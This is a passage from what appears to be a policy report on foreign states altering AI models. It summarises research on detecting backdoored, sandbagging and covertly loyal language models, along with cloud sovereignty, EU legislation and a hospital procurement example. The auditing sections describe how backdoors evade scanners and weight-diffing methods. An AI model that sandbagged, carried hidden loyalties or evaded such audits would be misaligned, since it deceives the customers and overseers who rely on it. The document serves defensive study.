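Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Results from one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable error rate, and the auditors had done better in a trial with simpler models. Still, the exercise shows that skilled auditors with access to the weights can do worse than chance against a determined opponent.

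AuditBench is a larger sample of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

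Ten guesses is generous, and the results don't measure false alarms because every model had a hidden alteration. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might do better.

Lamerton and Roger's tests are closer to what the Arvenian ministry would worry about. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, each with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. Five scripted ways of questioning the models never exposed the loyalty unless the tester knew the politician's name. Knowing the condition that activated the loyalty didn't help. Even with the name, the highest success rate for any method and model was 17%.

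False alarms appeared once Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the name and the condition. The three loyal models then showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. A ministry that suspects a particular bias should therefore also run the same test on a model it has no reason to suspect.

### Comparing a model before and after an update

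A tester who has the weights of two versions of a model can look for what changed without guessing which input triggers the altered behavior. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the old weights from the new ones and find the main directions of change. They then monitor the model as it runs and flag any input that pushes its internal activity unusually far in one of those directions.

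Across nine kinds of backdoored model, the software flagged 93% to 100% of answers to prompts containing the trigger, with false alarms on under 1% of harmless prompts. It detects a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so it monitors a model in use rather than inspecting it beforehand. It also learns what is normal from ordinary traffic. If the ministry's own name were the trigger, the ministry would have to calibrate the software on other people's text, because the software might otherwise learn to treat the altered behaviour as normal.

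*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoors, all in one 4-billion-parameter model. The best method turned the differences between weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten included a word that revealed the backdoor. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words.

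The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false because the methods were picking up the extra training rather than the backdoor. Anyone buying a detection tool should ask whether its maker ran this kind of control.

*Diff Mining* (2026) introduces a method that compares the probabilities two versions of a model give to each possible next word. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, it did as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors but much worse on backdoors trained to leave no trace on normal text. Comparing the versions' weights still worked on those backdoors but failed against other kinds of concealment. An auditor should therefore use at least two methods.

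A tester who has no earlier version of the model can start from a different public model, using the method from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that singled out China-sensitive politics in Qwen2.5. The tester still needs the suspect model's weights. One test model gave slanted answers only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position, which closely resembles the ministry's case.

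The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.63 for that model, compared with 0.31 for a random order. Its scores for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.91. Prompts that only resembled the trigger also ranked high, so the tester didn't need to guess the exact trigger. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a tester who didn't know the triggers might not have any such prompts.

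Researchers can also compare models from different companies. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, searched the internal activity of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 for patterns found in only one of them. They found one in Qwen3 for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either pattern changed the model's answers in the expected direction. In a simulation, their method found more of the real differences than older versions, but usually produced more false positives. The method is good for finding slants nobody thought to test for, though ordinary training text could have produced both the Qwen3 and Llama patterns.

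### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, but not an earlier version of the model or any knowledge of the backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then ranks suspicious phrases by how they affect the model's attention and how predictable they make its output.

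According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the arithmetic used for random prompts, zero false alarms in 13 models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

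Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. This estimate holds only if the backdoor resembles those used to test the scanner. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and a backdoor that made tariff advice subtly worse wouldn't produce one.

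*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. The simplest method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but this overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list.

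The searches also produced many false triggers. In one model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so finding a token that did this was not evidence of a backdoor. Also measuring how each token affected the model's normal safeguards removed most of the false triggers. But Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. Token searches had the most difficulty with a model that turned negative whenever a conversation concerned a particular person, without needing a special word.

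Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested by reading the weights without running the model. Both base models were tiny, with around 360 million parameters. In eight further models designed to defeat the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

Backdoors can survive later safety training, so a model still needs scanning after an update. None of these scanners works on a hosted model unless the provider shares the weights, so most foreign customers can only look for backdoors by questioning the model.

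### Who or what caused an alteration

Suppose the ministry finds that its assistant gives worse advice about Belmark's grain. Belmark's government might have ordered the change, an employee might have made it alone, or someone outside the company might have planted text where the company collects training data. It might also be an accident. Microsoft notes that both malicious changes and innocent failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

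The content of an alteration is weak evidence of its origin. A slant towards Belmark could come from Belmark's newspapers in the training data, or a third country could have planted it to discredit Belmark's AI companies. Better evidence would have to come from the provider's records.

| Record | What it could help settle |
|---|---|
| Saved copies of earlier weights | When the behaviour first appeared |
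| Training data, with the source of each item | Whether particular examples taught it |
| Change logs, with names and approvals | Who made the change and who knew |
| Past hidden instructions and filters for each account | Whether the change was outside the weights or aimed at one customer |
| Legal demands and notes of contact with officials | Whether a government asked for it |

An investigator could run the suspicious prompts on each saved version of the model until the behaviour appeared, then examine the data and changes added since the previous version. If retraining without the suspect data removed the behaviour, the data was probably the cause. Attestation could help confirm which version was running on a given day, but it would not show why anyone had changed it.

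Training data can help a lot in finding a hidden alteration. Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of their findings about OLMo, an open model, against its published training data. Outsiders can't do this with most commercial models. When Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of their own training data, five of the seven items it rated most worrying were planted. In a mix with only about 3% planted items, one of the three rated most worrying was planted.

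But planted examples don't show who planted them, and an attacker may have deleted them. Logs of who added the data would then matter more than the data itself.

Proving that a state was responsible would probably require the last record in the table, which is also the record most likely to be under a gag order. If an official only hinted in a meeting, even complete records might show only an approved product update.

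## Reducing exposure to another state's orders

A foreign customer can limit what a provider is able to do when a government order arrives. Most products sold for this purpose protect data but do much less to protect the customer from having service cut off. A customer can reliably stop a provider from altering a model already in use only by running the weights on its own machines.

| Protection | Against disclosure and surveillance | Against a cut-off | Against alteration |
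|---|---|---|---|
| Local data storage | Weak if the provider can still reach the data | None | None |
| Customer-held keys | Good for stored files, none for live chats | None | None |
| Confidential computing | Good, if the hardware is secure | None | Partial |
| Cloud run by local staff | Partial | Buys time | Partial, if staff inspect updates |
| Weights on the customer's machines | Strong | Strong for the installed version | Strong after delivery |
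| A second supplier | None | Good, if another state controls it | Helps with detection |
| Contract terms | Weak | May delay it | Weak, but may allow a claim for damages |
| Published counts of demands | None | None | None |

### Protecting data

Storing data locally helps against a state whose power depends on where the data is. Keeping chats on a server in Frankfurt gives a European some legal protection from China's Data Security Law, but little from the US CLOUD Act, which applies wherever the data is.

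On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, about French citizens' data that the state entrusts to the company. Carniaux said he couldn't guarantee under oath that the data would never go to the US government without French authorities' agreement, but added that this had never happened. He said Microsoft would resist unfounded requests and try to redirect them to the customer. His answer concerned data, so we can't infer from it what Microsoft would do about an order to change a product.

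Customers can keep their own encryption keys. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that lets customers store keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to the company. But keeping the keys doesn't protect a live chat, which the model has to read. Chavez notes that encryption also generally doesn't protect metadata, such as who used a service and when.

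Confidential computing partly protects customers against another state's orders. The chip keeps a program's memory encrypted while the program runs, so the people operating the server can't read it, and attestation lets the customer check the software before sending any data. A provider that received a disclosure order would then have no readable chats to produce. Secretly changing the model's behavior also becomes harder, as long as the check covers the hidden instructions and filters. Confidential computing doesn't prevent the provider from switching the server off.

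### Clouds run by local staff

American cloud companies now sell several kinds of product as "sovereign cloud". In the simplest, the American company runs everything and adds controls such as local storage and encryption keys held by the customer. In others, a local company runs the cloud on American technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, uses Google technology, and Bleu, a French joint venture, uses Microsoft technology. The most isolated clouds run on the customer's premises or in a secure facility, disconnected from the American company's network and sometimes from the internet.

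Local operation can reduce exposure to foreign orders. An order to Google wouldn't directly bind S3NS's French staff, whereas Google would have to obey it in a data centre it ran itself. But S3NS depends on Google for updates. If the US government stopped those updates, the cloud could presumably keep running for a while, but newly discovered flaws would go unrepaired. An update could also contain an alteration that went unnoticed if nobody in France inspected it.

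Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has EU-resident staff and is separate from Amazon's other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore think it offers narrower legal protection than the clouds that French partners own.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest any order to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. A company outside US jurisdiction wouldn't need to make these promises, and Meinhardt and colleagues read them as an implicit admission that both companies are still subject to it. Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which Chavez says European partners could use if the company had to stop service. None of the promises described in either source covers an order to change a model's answers.

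OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for governments, offers local hosting and models adapted to local languages. It doesn't let customers inspect or modify the underlying model, so a ministry that joined would still rely on OpenAI's word about what the model contains. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such products often rearrange dependence without removing it. Their Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the four authors consults for Google, but the brief is fairly critical of all four companies.

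### Suppliers, contracts and published counts

A second supplier mainly protects a customer against a cut-off. If two suppliers each had a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year, and the risks were unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 1 in 400. The risks are related if both suppliers are American, because one government can stop both. The customer also needs to practise switching. A hospital that has never run its prompts on the backup model will discover the differences only after it has lost its main one.

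A second model also makes some alterations easier to notice. If two unrelated assistants start to disagree about Belmark's grain after years of similar answers, the Arvenian ministry has a reason to investigate, though either model could be the one that changed.

Contracts can't stop a lawful order, but some terms are still worth asking for:

- notice of any legal demand, or notice as soon as a gag order ends
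- a promise to send demands to the customer first and to challenge those that conflict with local law
- a fixed model version for a stated period, with notice of changes to its weights, hidden instructions, filters or routing
- the reason for any suspension, and the law behind it
- the right to take prompts, records and customised settings to another supplier.

The term on changes matters most for covert weakening, because it would give a customer that found proof something specific to sue over. Contracts also help when a company acts on its own initiative. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without any US order.

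Publishing counts of government demands doesn't block those demands. Companies could make their reports more useful by stating that they have never changed a model at a government's request. Cloudflare, an American internet company, already publishes similar statements, including one that it has never weakened its encryption at the request of law enforcement or anyone else. If such a statement disappeared, customers might suspect that it was no longer true. No court has settled whether a US gag order could force a company to keep repeating a statement that had become false.

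### The EU's sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US cut off Anthropic's two best models, the European Commission proposed a package of laws to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

The main bill for AI users is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four assurance levels. The *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the detailed criteria. The Irish law firm William Fry discusses on Mondaq who could meet them and gives the Commission's working assumptions about how much public-sector work each level would cover.

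| Level | Main requirements | Who could probably meet it | Share of public-sector work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with its equipment and customers' data there | European providers and the large American ones | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, an outside audit, and protection from foreign access, disruption and sanctions | European providers, and perhaps American ones with a well-separated European business | About 20% |
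| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens, and no foreign control unless the Commission has approved the country | European providers, including some that use American technology | The remainder, about 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of how its software develops | European providers with little dependence on foreign software | About 1% |

Even Level 1 would probably exclude clouds under Chinese control. A foreign-controlled provider has to guarantee that its home country doesn't make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China's two-day reporting rule would prevent a Chinese company from promising this.

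The large American companies have the most to lose at Level 2. To qualify, a provider under foreign control would have to show that no foreign state could read customers' data, disrupt or degrade the service, or make the provider apply sanctions that EU law doesn't accept. William Fry thinks American providers can still qualify if they separate their European operations enough. Chavez thinks the bill threatens to shut them out of the middle levels. Chavez's view seems closer to the bill's wording, since an American parent company can't lawfully ignore US sanctions, but much will depend on what auditors accept as adequate separation. Virkkunen has conceded that American firms would find the top levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act is in force.

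#### What the levels leave out

The ban on degrading a service comes closer to addressing covert weakening than anything the cloud companies have promised, but it would be hard to enforce because the criteria don't mention model weights. They require source-code audits of some foreign software, and EU law defines software as computer code, which may not include weights. Even if it did, an audit would find little in a file of several hundred billion numbers. A European-owned cloud could probably offer a Chinese open-weight model at Level 3, because the ownership test applies to the provider and its subcontractors, and a developer that only publishes weights is neither.

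The criteria also don't cover hardware, so a Level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. Providers must tell their auditors about anything that might affect their status, but a US gag order could stop an American-controlled provider from doing so.

#### Who would have to comply

National governments would have a year from the law's entry into force to decide which public activities need Level 2 or above. These could include health, energy, transport and defence. If an activity needed a different cloud, the public body would have up to 12 months to move. It could buy an unrecognised service if nothing suitable existed, if a similar tender had recently failed, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. Private companies in critical sectors could carry out the same assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some of them to.

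The bill is still a proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, describes support from several European groups and opposition mostly from outside the EU. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) covers a report on the bill that the European Parliament presented a week earlier. William Fry doesn't expect the bill to be adopted before 2027. The rules would apply a year after entry into force, so they couldn't bind anyone before 2028, and the levels may change by then.

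Critics disagree about whether the bill does too much or too little. Peters (2026), writing for CCIA, calls it discriminatory in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help an open European alternative grow. The Commission assumes that 70% of public-sector work would stay at a level the big American providers can reach, which gives Warso and Irion's argument some support.

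### Ownership rules and limits on US power

The case for ownership rules is that every other legal protection is weak. A company under US jurisdiction has to obey US orders whatever it has promised its customers, as Carniaux accepted, so Europe can avoid that legal duty only by using companies that aren't subject to it. Europe can do this without US consent, and public contracts could support providers that would otherwise struggle to grow. European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and three foreign companies now hold over 70%.

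Chavez replies that focusing on ownership is a mistake, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models, any of which the US can cut off. He thinks Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, when only the US government can agree to limit its own powers.

He is right about the inputs, but a shortage of new chips would hurt a European provider over months, whereas losing access to the model would stop work the same day. Ownership rules also help less outside the EU. A French provider would be as foreign to the Arvenian ministry as an American one, and it would be subject to French orders.

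#### Chavez's proposed rules

Chavez proposes that the US bind itself through agreements with allies and trusted partners that meet security commitments in return. The agreements would protect systems with public consequences, such as hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

- **Grounds.** The US could cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, a serious security breach or stealing model weights.
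- **Notice.** It would normally warn the partner, allow time to fix the problem and name its legal authority, so nobody could pass the cut-off off as the provider's own decision. A faster procedure would cover narrowly defined emergencies.
- **Breadth.** If it restricted a whole model, it would have to justify this and choose the narrowest effective form, instead of excluding every foreigner at once.
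- **Continuity.** A full cut-off would come last, after steps such as slowing the service or a supervised handover. AI systems behind essential services such as health care would keep running even then.

Under Chavez's proposal, US authorities conducting criminal investigations would normally ask a foreign public body for its own data before going to its provider. Such advance notice wouldn't work for foreign intelligence, so he would instead write the existing protections for foreigners into statute. He would test these measures through the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected sales abroad, and later put the terms into law.

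Under these rules, the June 2026 order would probably have been narrower and come with a warning, unless officials had used the emergency procedure. The rules cover cut-offs and access to data, but they don't forbid the US from having a model altered. A secret alteration also wouldn't trigger the notice that makes the other rules enforceable.

#### Precedents

The nearest precedent for AI supply is the Trump administration's promise that the United Arab Emirates will have continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. Chavez notes that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cut-offs. It covers chips, so it gives an Emirati ministry no assurance about the output of an American model. Still, it shows that Washington will make a public commitment to a favoured buyer, and breaking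 that commitment would do Washington some harm.

GPS, the US satellite navigation system, is a better precedent for alteration. The US used to deliberately make the civil signal less accurate worldwide. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without this ability. A future president could break a promise not to degrade the signal, but couldn't degrade it this way on satellites that lack the feature. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably to make secret changes detectable, for example with public software logs.

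Chavez hopes that American commitments would persuade the Commission to approve US-controlled providers. The bill lets the Commission do this at Level 3, but only for a country that has "no measures in place" to make a provider degrade or disrupt its service. A promise to use sanctions sparingly would leave the power to impose them in place. For the US to qualify, Congress would probably have to restrict that power, or the Commission would have to interpret its test generously.

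### Running downloaded weights

A customer that runs open weights on its own machines doesn't need the developer's permission or cooperation to keep using them. The weights are only numbers and can't contact anyone by themselves, but software that comes with them might. The customer should therefore block outgoing connections and use a file format that can't contain program code. A model with tools such as email or a web browser needs stricter limits, because a backdoored model could use them to send data out.

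Publishing the weights also makes it harder to target one customer, since researchers anywhere can examine the same file. If a company privately delivers a closed model to one ministry, that model is just as hard to alter afterwards, but the company could have prepared the copy specially for that ministry.

A customer that runs its own copy of a model takes on work that a hosted provider would do. A provider can often repair a serious flaw in a hosted model for all users within days of its discovery. A hospital with its own copy has to hear about the flaw, then obtain, test and install a newer version, and some hospitals will put this off. If the developer's government has stopped the next release, there may be no newer version to install. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend open-weight models to reduce dependence on a model's developer, but point out that running them at scale usually still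 requires proprietary hardware and cloud services.

Downloaded weights also keep the slants they were trained with, whether Chinese or American. But unlike a customer of a closed hosted model, the owner of a copy can retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

#### The House chairs' report

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), by the cybersecurity news site The Record, covers a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published on 20 November 2026. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are good, cheap and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract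 work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The warning about removal is sensible, since a company that builds its products around one model will find it expensive to replace. The security risk depends on how a company uses the model. China can't alter a copy running in Airbnb's data centre. No backdoor is publicly known, but nobody can rule one out, which is a good reason not to use Chinese models in power stations.

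If Congress adopted the ban on using Chinese models for federal contract work, a European company that supplies a US agency might have to stop using them, at least for that work. The US would then influence which model a foreign company uses without changing the model itself.

### A hospital network's choice

Suppose a network of public hospitals in the EU wants an assistant to summarise patient records and draft letters. It compares an American model hosted in an EU data centre, an American or European model run on the hospitals' own machines, and a Chinese open-weight model run the same way. In both local options, the machines have no outside connection.

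| Demand from the provider's home state | Hosted American model | American or European model, run locally | Chinese open-weight model, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure order | Can reach stored chats, despite the EU location | The developer has no chats to hand over | Same |
| Continuing surveillance | The provider can copy new chats | Nothing to copy | Nothing to copy |
| Cut-off order | Service stops at once | The installed copy still works, but a licence may lapse and updates may stop | The installed copy still works, but China may restrict later versions |
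| Open alteration order | Can change the next answer | Affects only a new version, which the hospitals can decline | Same, but China's content rules have probably shaped the current version |
| Secret alteration order | Can target the hospitals' account | Only before delivery, and a private copy could be targeted | Only before release, and in everyone's copy |
| Leverage | Changes may look like ordinary updates | Limited to later versions | Limited to later versions |

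Both local options are much safer than the hosted model against every demand in the table, but the hospitals also have to consider the quality of the work. A foreign government has little to gain from slanting a discharge letter, so secret alteration is probably the least likely of these demands. A weaker model, however, could harm patients every week by missing drug interactions. If the hosted model is clearly better at clinical work, the network might reasonably use it with customer-held keys and confidential computing, and keep a local model ready in case access is cut off.

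If a local model does the work nearly as well, it is the better choice for patient records. The network should test candidates on its own letters, in its own language. A Chinese model might do well, since its evasions on political topics would rarely matter in a cardiology ward, but the hospitals would have to scan it for backdoors and accept that a scan can miss one. An American or European open-weight model of similar quality would need the same scan but would avoid most of the political risk. Staff could still use a hosted model for work that doesn't involve patient data, such as searching the medical literature.

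The EU bill might also lead the network to use local machines. Health is one of the sectors that could need Level 2 or above, and an American provider might not qualify. The assurance levels wouldn't apply to a hospital that runs a model on its own computers, because it isn't buying a cloud service.
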